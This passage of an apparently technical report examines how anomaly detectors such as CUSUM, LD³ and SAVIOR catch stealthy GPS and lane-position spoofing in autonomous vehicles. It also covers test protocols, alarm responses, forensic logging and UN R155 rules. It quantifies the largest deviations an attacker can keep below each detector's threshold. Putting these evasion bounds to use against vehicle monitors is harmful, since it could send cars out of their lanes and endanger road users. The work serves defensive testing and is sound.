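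The detection rate for this attacker is zero at every threshold, because the attacker adjusts the attack to stay below it. Urbina and colleagues therefore measure the largest deviation per unit of time that raises no alarm, and plot it against the average time between false alarms. In a tank that overflowed after a deviation of 0.3 m, a limit on single readings prevented an overflow only at thresholds that caused many false alarms, while CUSUM prevented it with about one false alarm every 170 minutes.

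In *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in data from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. Their detector flagged 82.8 per cent of random changes to single channels. They then paired groups of one to four channels with four predictions about the rig's condition. In 64.7 per cent of these combinations, a small coordinated change could shift the prediction with almost no effect on the detector's output.

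That figure comes from an approximation for small changes, so many of the combinations would not allow a usable attack. In a separate set of 680 cases, a search for complete attacks succeeded in 94, or 14 per cent. The same detector protected some predictions much better than others. A car's detector could similarly protect following distance well but lane position poorly, so each harm needs its own test.

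Few real attackers would know a detector this well. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* uses full knowledge as a worst-case benchmark, and an attacker who knows less can do no better.

### The largest residual CUSUM allows

For CUSUM, the worst case follows directly from the formula. At each sample the detector adds |r(k)| − b to its total S and never lets the total fall below zero, so

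S(k) ≥ S(k−1) + |r(k)| − b

There is no alarm as long as S(k) is at most τ, which limits the residual to

|r(k)| ≤ τ + b − S(k−1)

This limit is highest, at τ + b, when the total is zero. A residual of that size lifts the total to τ, and from then on each residual can be at most b. The attacker gains more room only by keeping the residual below b for a while. Adding up the first inequality over n samples, starting from a total of zero, gives a limit on the average:

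average |r| ≤ b + τ/n

The threshold τ therefore matters mainly for brief deviations, since the allowance b limits lasting ones however low the designer sets τ. The setting that met the fleet's false-alarm target earlier, with b = 0.10 m and τ = 1.9 m at ten samples per second, allows a single residual of 2 m, but an average residual of only 0.29 m over one second and 0.12 m over ten seconds.

### A limit on distance: LD³

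A limit on the residual also limits the car's real position if the baseline is an independent reference, such as the lane camera in LD³. With LD³'s settings of b = 0.6 m and τ = 0.1 m, the residual can reach 0.7 m once and 0.6 m after that without raising an alarm. If the camera is accurate and the controller keeps the reported position in the middle of the lane, the car's real offset is as large as the residual.

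Shen and colleagues give only the 0.7 m figure, at which a car on the highway just touches the lane line. But a car cannot move 10 cm sideways and back between checks a twentieth of a second apart, so 0.6 m is the better guide to where it can stay unnoticed. At 0.6 m, a car on the highway is still 10 cm inside its lane, but it would be over the line on a local road, where Reid and colleagues put the limit for a full-size car at 0.42 m.

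Lane detection errors can hide more of the deviation. If the camera system measures the car as 0.29 m closer to the lane centre than it is, the car can be 0.29 m further out before the alarm sounds. Shen and colleagues calculated the one-off limits below for their four recorded drives. The last column applies the same reasoning to the lasting limit, assuming that the average error persists in one direction.

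| Drive | Average camera error | One-off limit, average error | One-off limit, large error | Lasting limit, average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local road 1 | 0.12 m | 0.82 m | 1.06 m | 0.72 m |
| Local road 2 | 0.14 m | 0.84 m | 1.14 m | 0.74 m |
| Highway 1 | 0.29 m | 0.99 m | 1.29 m | 0.89 m |
| Highway 2 | 0.20 m | 0.90 m | 1.23 m | 0.80 m |

A large error here is three standard deviations above the average. The largest deviations are 0.99 m with an average error and 1.29 m with a large one. Shen and colleagues conclude that LD³ limits the attack effectively, because all the deviations they report are too small for the car to leave the pavement (that takes 1.3 m on these local roads and 1.9 m on the highways). But every deviation in the table is above 0.7 m, so a car on the highway would be over the lane line and could hit a vehicle alongside.

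The researchers also call the assumptions behind these figures very unrealistic, because the attacker would have to know where the camera makes its errors and control the computed position precisely and instantly. This objection is fair for an attacker who transmits false GPS signals from outside the car, but weaker for an intruder in the car's software who can read the camera's output, because large errors are not that rare. The researchers estimate that they occur in 0.3 per cent of checks, or about 200 times an hour at 20 checks a second.

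The limit no longer applies if the attacker also controls the camera. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* describes the extreme case, in which an attacker who knows the whole system and controls both its sensor data and its commands is provably undetectable.

### A limit on speed: SAVIOR

Because SAVIOR's Kalman filter gradually follows a false position, a limit on the residual restricts how fast the car can drift, but not how far. In the earlier example, a constant residual of 4 cm let the false position move 1 cm per step. At ten steps per second, that is 10 cm per second, so a car with 0.8 m of room reaches the lane line in eight seconds.

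Quinonez and colleagues measured how far a drone could deviate under attacks that stayed just below the detector's threshold, using SAVIOR and their version of the older linear method. In one test, the drone received false altitude data for 20 seconds. It crashed without an alarm when monitored by the linear detector, but with SAVIOR its altitude changed slowly and returned to the correct level when the attack ended. When both detectors had the same average time between false alarms, SAVIOR also allowed smaller deviations within 35 seconds.

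These worst-case tests all used a drone, so the distances do not apply to a car. The ranking could also depend on the weather. In a simulation, wind gusts caused false alarms in SAVIOR, and raising the alarm threshold to prevent them would let larger attacks go undetected. The researchers prevented the false alarms without raising the threshold by adding wind measurements to the model.

### Learned monitors in a lane-keeping simulation

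Learned detectors can have an equally wide gap between their detection of obvious and stealth attacks. For *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, researchers at Ohio State University simulated a small electric car changing lanes at 5.6 m/s. They evaluated a chi-squared test, a monitor that reports missing messages, and five neural networks that monitor data on a car's internal network. They set the thresholds so that 1 per cent of normal samples would cause an alarm. The table shows the share of samples that caused an alarm during each attack on the reported lane position.

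| Attack | Five learned detectors | Chi-squared test | Missing-message monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | 99–100% | 79% | 0% |
| Replay of older data | 65–79% | 8% | 0% |
| Frozen value | 61–66% | 5% | 0% |
| No data | 0% | 0.3% | 100% |
| Stealth attack | 1.6–2.4% | 0.3% | 0% |

During the stealth attack, the car moved up to 1.25 m off its reference path. It spent 9.21 of the 9.6 seconds outside a corridor that extended 0.9 m to each side, while the reported position followed the planned lane change.

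In practice the monitors would probably do even worse. The simulation produced 1,000 samples a second, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means ten false alarms a second. A threshold suitable for real driving would have to be much higher and would flag less of the attack. The small excess over 1 per cent may not be due to the attack, because the lane change was new to the monitors and the paper gives no alarm rates for the same manoeuvre without an attack. The chi-squared test flagged the same 0.3 per cent of samples when the position data was missing, so that rate may be normal for this manoeuvre.

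The figures are averages over three runs of one 12-second simulation, so other roads and manoeuvres could give different rates. The car also moved sideways too fast for this to be a slow drift. It spent at most 0.4 seconds of the attack inside the corridor, so its sideways speed must have been roughly 2 m/s, which is very fast for a car travelling at 5.6 m/s.

An independent lane reference would probably have exposed the gap between the reported and real positions, although the researchers did not test this. With LD³'s settings, a difference of 1.25 m adds 0.65 m to the total in a single check, well above the 0.1 m threshold, so an average camera error would not have hidden it.

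However, the reference would have to reach the detector by a separate path. In many cars, a camera supplies the lane position. If an attacker alters the camera's data on the way to the controller, a detector that reads the same message has no independent reference. The detector would also have to keep track of which lane it is measuring from during the lane change. Even then, the alarm might have come too late to keep the car in the corridor. A car moving away from its path at 2 m/s goes from 0.7 m to 0.9 m off it in a tenth of a second, while stopping from a driving speed of 5.6 m/s takes 1.4 seconds at a deceleration of 4 m/s².

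### Detectability in risk ratings

Car manufacturers can rate such threats with ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. The rating combines the severity of the harm with the feasibility of the attack, which depends on the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment required. It does not include whether the car's monitors would detect the attack. All five attacks in the table therefore receive the highest risk value, 5.

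The Ohio State researchers propose adding the measured response of the monitors:

risk = 1 + I × F × E

I and F are the standard's numerical values for impact and feasibility, and their product is 4 for each of the five attacks. E is the share of samples that the best monitor does not flag. The best monitor flags 2.4 per cent of samples from the stealth attack, so the risk stays at about 4.9. The risk falls to 1.8 for replayed data and to 1.0 for random values.

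This would show a manufacturer which attacks its monitors do not cover. But E counts samples, and a high share of flagged samples does not mean that an alarm came in time. The frozen value keeps a risk of 2.35 because the best monitor missed a third of the samples, although at 1,000 samples a second the first alarm probably came almost immediately. Conversely, an attack could receive a low rating even if every alarm came after the car had left its lane. A better basis for E would be the share of attack runs without a useful alarm, measured at a tolerable false-alarm rate. The manufacturer would also have to update E whenever someone found an attack that the monitors miss.

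### A test protocol

The test should use the finished detector, with its baseline, allowance and threshold already fixed:

1. Run the detector without an attack on routes that the designer did not use for training or tuning. Continue long enough to support the claimed false-alarm rate, and report the average driving time between false alarms.
2. Simulate drift at a range of speeds on other unseen routes, in both directions, from millimetres per second to a sudden jump. Include bends, worn lane lines and a drift that stops just below the allowance.
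3. Calculate the greatest deviation that can pass without an alarm, including errors in the reference. Repeat this for every threshold under consideration.
4. For each drift speed, report the delay, the deviation at the alarm and the greatest deviation before the car is safe, together with the false-alarm rate from the first step.

Urbina and colleagues recommend measuring false alarms on real operating data, because simulated disturbances are less realistic, and measuring harm in simulation, where a crash can't injure anyone. The simulation needs a working controller, since the harm depends on how the car reacts to the false data. Tests also need more than one drift speed. When Urbina and colleagues falsified the level readings from a water tank at three different rates, two of the attacks made the tank overflow and the third did not.

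The test should also record where the car ends up, because Sun and colleagues showed that a car's driving style can look normal on the way to a wrong destination.

The table gives an example of the fourth step, using LD³'s settings. It assumes a car at 25 m/s that touches the lane line at 0.7 m, an accurate camera and no noise. The last column also assumes the car keeps steering by the false position while it brakes, which LD³'s response is designed to avoid.

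| Drift | Delay | Deviation at the alarm | Greatest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.4 s | 0.68 m | 3.8 m |
| 0.1 m/s | 6.3 s | 0.63 m | 1.3 m |
| 0.05 m/s | 12.5 s | 0.62 m | 0.9 m |
| 5 mm/s | 121 s | 0.61 m | 0.6 m |
| Stops at 0.59 m | No alarm | – | 0.59 m |

The detector does best against the fastest drift if judged by delay alone, but that drift takes the car furthest out of its lane. The 5 mm/s drift goes undetected for two minutes, but the car stops before it reaches the line. The last drift never raises an alarm, so the car could drive 0.59 m off centre indefinitely. That is just inside the lane on this highway but too far on a narrower road.

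If the test finds a harmful deviation that goes undetected, adding a reference can help. Changing the threshold may not, because how large a deviation can persist without an alarm depends on the allowance and the reference. In a test on crop data from five sources, Chebolu and colleagues found six combinations of sources in which a harmful change could escape their linear detector. Adding a direct check on fertilizer use reduced these to two, and adding another on the area planted removed both.

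## Responding to an alarm

When a detector raises an alarm, the car is still moving and may still be steering by the false signal, so braking alone may not keep it on the road. Shen and colleagues calculated what would happen if a car braked as hard as its software allows but kept steering by the falsified position. On one highway drive, LD³ detected all the attacks, but over 75 per cent of them would still have moved the car more than 1.9 m, enough to leave the pavement.

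The reason is the time it takes to stop. On the highway drives, the cars averaged 27.3 m/s when the alarm sounded, so they needed about seven seconds and 93 m to stop when braking at 4 m/s². On the local roads, they averaged only 3.8 m/s and stopped in less than a second.

### Matching the response to the evidence

The car can do several things between ignoring an alarm and stopping. The table is a suggested starting point, not a tested design.

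| Response | Evidence needed | Time left | Cost if there is no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record evidence | Unusual residuals, even below the threshold | Any | Some storage |
| Cross-check with another sensor | Running total at, say, half the threshold | More than the check takes | Almost none |
| Slow down | Total above the threshold, cause unknown | Enough for gentle braking | A short delay |
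| Stop using the suspect signal | A trusted reference shows which signal is wrong | Any, if the other signals are good enough to steer by | Less accurate driving |
| Stop the vehicle | The car no longer has a position it can trust | Little more than the stopping time | A stationary car in traffic |
| Alert the operator | Any alarm that changes the driving | Any, but the car must not wait for a reply | Staff time |
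| Alert the fleet | A confirmed false signal, or similar alarms in several cars | Any | Delays for many cars |

The right response depends on the drift speed. In the earlier time budget, a car at 25 m/s with 0.8 m of room and a drift of 5 cm/s must start full braking before it is 49 cm off centre. With the CUSUM setting that met the fleet's false-alarm target, the alarm sounds at 24 cm, which leaves about five seconds before the car must brake. If it slows gently to 15 m/s in that time, it needs less time to stop and gains another 2.5 seconds for a cross-check.

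If the car drifts at 10 cm/s, the alarm sounds when it is 30 cm off course, and full braking stops it about 93 cm off course, over the lane line. The car must therefore immediately brake and also stop using the false position. An attack like FusionRipper can speed up the drift, so assuming the faster drift is safer when the speed is uncertain.

A car that stops using a signal needs something to replace it. TRACER, for example, estimates the true gap and speed after an attack on car following. Shen and colleagues note that earlier recovery methods replaced the attacked sensor with a motion model, whose error grows, and relied on a human to take over soon, but a driverless car has nobody on board to do that.

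Fleet alerts also need protection. In a presentation summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the United Kingdom warned that an operator under cyberattack could send unauthorised requests to automated vehicles. An attacker who can send a false "stop" message to every car may not need to tamper with their sensors to disrupt the fleet.

### The danger of an unnecessary stop

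Shen and colleagues argue that stopping in the lane should not normally cause a collision if the vehicle behind keeps a safe distance, but many drivers follow too closely. If a car brakes from 27.3 m/s at 4 m/s² and the driver 20 m behind reacts after 1.5 seconds, that driver has to brake at more than 5.2 m/s² to avoid a crash.

Whether to stop at every alarm therefore depends on what share of alarms are real. Suppose that ignoring a real attack does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop (an invented ratio). Stopping is then worthwhile if more than about 1 per cent of alarms are real. In the earlier example, with one attacked trip in 100,000, about 1 per cent were real, so the decision is close. A quick cross-check that removed most of the false alarms without losing real ones would make stopping much easier to justify.

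An attacker may also want the car to stop, and can trigger LD³ by misleading the lane camera even when the car's position is correct. If alarms recur at the same place, the operator should inspect the road there before sending more cars through.

Official statistics may miss some badly placed stops. In an April 2026 proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the standards body SAE noted that draft rules for automated driving required manufacturers to report when a car failed to reach a "mitigated risk condition", such as a safe stop, but not when it reached that condition in an unsafe place.

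### How LD³ stops the car

LD³ stops the car in its lane because pulling over, or driving on, would require an accurate position. Its planner follows the lane's centre line and slows the car at 4 m/s². Shen and colleagues bypassed Apollo's normal planner, which needs positions accurate to a few centimetres and made the steering unstable when they were less accurate.

To steer during the stop, LD³ combines the fused position with the camera's lane measurement in a Kalman filter. It doesn't assume that the camera is right. Instead, it gives less weight to whichever source has reported larger offsets from the lane centre. If A is the sum of recent offsets from the fused position and C is the sum from the camera, ignoring direction, the uncertainties are:

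R(position) = λ√(A/C) + (1 − λ)u(position)

R(camera) = λ√(C/A) + (1 − λ)u(camera)

Here u is each source's self-reported uncertainty, and λ sets how much the recent offsets count. A higher R means less weight.

Suppose the false position places the car at a constant 1.2 m to the right of the centre, while the camera correctly places it 0.3 m to the left. With λ = 1, R is 2 for the position and 0.5 for the camera. If the filter weights each source by 1/R and ignores its own earlier estimate, the position gets a weight of 20 per cent and the camera 80 per cent. The weighted offsets are then 0.24 m to the right and 0.24 m to the left, which cancel out, so the car stays 0.3 m left of the centre. If the car used only the false position, it would steer another 1.2 m to the left.

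A slow drift could be harder to correct, because the controller keeps the reported position near the centre. If the reported position is 0.05 m to the right and the camera correctly shows the car 0.60 m to the left, the camera gets only 8 per cent of the weight because its offset is larger. The combined offset is again zero, so the car would not steer back and would stop about 0.6 m off centre, which is over the lane line on a narrow local road.

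This calculation leaves out the u terms and the filter's memory, which could give the camera more weight. In the published tests, cars steered back towards the centre, but those tests did not include a slow drift with a working controller. With a third measurement, the car could identify which source is wrong without relying on the size of the offsets.

### Results from recordings, simulation and a full-size chassis

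On the KAIST recordings, LD³'s full response kept all 562 attacks from reaching their goal. In four of them, all on the highway, the car passed the lane line at 0.7 m while braking but was back inside the lane when it stopped. On the night drive, the average offset after stopping was 0.17 m.

Shen and colleagues also tested the response when the camera data was false and the position was correct, using lane errors from 40 attacks in which a pattern on the road distorted the detected lane lines. No car reached the lane line during the stop, and the greatest deviation averaged 0.08 m. This case suits the weighting best because the false source gives the larger offset.

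The table compares the full response with braking alone and with no defence in simulation. It gives the greatest deviation from each run, in metres, averaged over ten runs.

| Road | Lane line reached at | Full response | Braking only | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane, low speed | 0.83 | 0.47 | 1.69 | 7.94 |
| Single lane, high speed | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.64 | 7.93 |
| San Francisco, straight | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.02 | 1.84 |
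| San Francisco, curved | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The car always stopped in its lane with the full response, but with braking alone it stopped across the line on the single-lane road and hit a kerb or lane divider in the city. The researchers took exact positions from the simulator and added the recorded attack error to them, so the tests did not use Apollo's own sensor fusion.

On the full-size chassis, the greatest deviation averaged 0.36 m at 4 m/s and 0.27 m at 2 m/s, over three runs at each speed. The chassis always stopped within 0.1 m of the centre, compared with more than 2 m off centre without LD³.

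The chassis test is encouraging, but it was easy because it did not rely on a real lane camera and a stop from 4 m/s takes little more than a second. The evidence for a seven-second highway stop comes only from recordings and simulation.

### Records an investigator needs

An investigator has to reconstruct what the car measured, what the detector calculated and how the car responded.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
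|---|---|
| Raw GPS, LiDAR, camera and inertial data | Which sensor changed first |
| Fused position and the weight of each source | How the error got through sensor fusion |
| Residuals and running totals | When the drift began and how fast it grew |
| Baseline version, operating context, allowance and threshold | Whether the alarm was correct for those settings |
| Software, map and calibration versions | Whether an update or repair explains the change |
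| Commands and measured motion | Whether the car did what its controller asked |
| Time and type of each response, and final position | Whether the response worked |

All of these need a common clock, because a difference of half a second can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect.

A recorder that saves only the seconds around a crash can miss the start of a slow attack. With LD³'s settings, a drift of 5 mm/s takes two minutes to raise an alarm, and drift across trips takes weeks. Storing the residuals for that long takes little space, since ten four-byte values recorded 20 times a second take up about 3 MB per hour. Camera and LiDAR data are far larger, so the car could keep them for a few minutes and save them permanently when the running total starts to rise.

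The recommendations GlobalAutoRegs summarises for data recorders in automated vehicles cover part of this list. They include time-stamped fallback responses, and vehicle motion and sensor information during events such as collisions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* adds that investigators should be able to retrieve the data through a publicly standardised interface. A drift alarm should also trigger a recording even when there is no crash, or the detector's most useful evidence may be lost.

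### What the regulations require

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets the cybersecurity rules for approving new vehicle types in countries that apply it. The version in force since 10 January 2025 includes these duties:

- The manufacturer must monitor continually for attacks, including on vehicles already on the road, and be able to detect them from vehicle data and logs.
- It must deal with threats that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe".
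- The vehicle type must have measures to detect and prevent attacks and to provide data for forensic analysis.
- The manufacturer must report its monitoring results at least once a year, including new attacks and whether its protections still work.

If the reporting or response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the certificate for the manufacturer's security management system. The regulation's list of threats also includes false satellite navigation messages, attempts to bypass monitoring and the deletion of event logs. The risk of deletion is a good reason to store a copy of the logs where the car's driving software cannot change it.

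The main provisions do not prescribe a behavioural baseline or a numerical detection threshold. The manufacturer has to choose its own methods and show through testing that they work before the car is approved. An approved car may therefore have no detector for slow drift in its driving.

The amendments under discussion in 2026 have other aims. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), a UN working party adopted a draft Supplement 4 in September to clarify the regulation's scope, and a vote is due in March 2027. Proposals from the spring concerned modified vehicles, approval authorities' responsibilities and risks from fleet operators.

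ISO/SAE 21434 also covers monitoring, evaluating security events and responding to incidents. It sets out processes and leaves the choice of detection technology to the manufacturer, so it does not supply a driving baseline or an alarm threshold either. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* notes that the requirements of Regulation No. 155 map closely to the standard. The standard's risk ratings do not include detectability, so the Ohio State researchers proposed adding it.

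New UN rules for automated driving would require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles' performance continuously and report on it after deployment (UN News, 2026). The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation No. 185, on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027.

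Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would make any identified cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit reportable, in line with Regulation No. 155 where it applies. A manufacturer would still have to decide whether an unexplained drift alarm counts as an identified threat.
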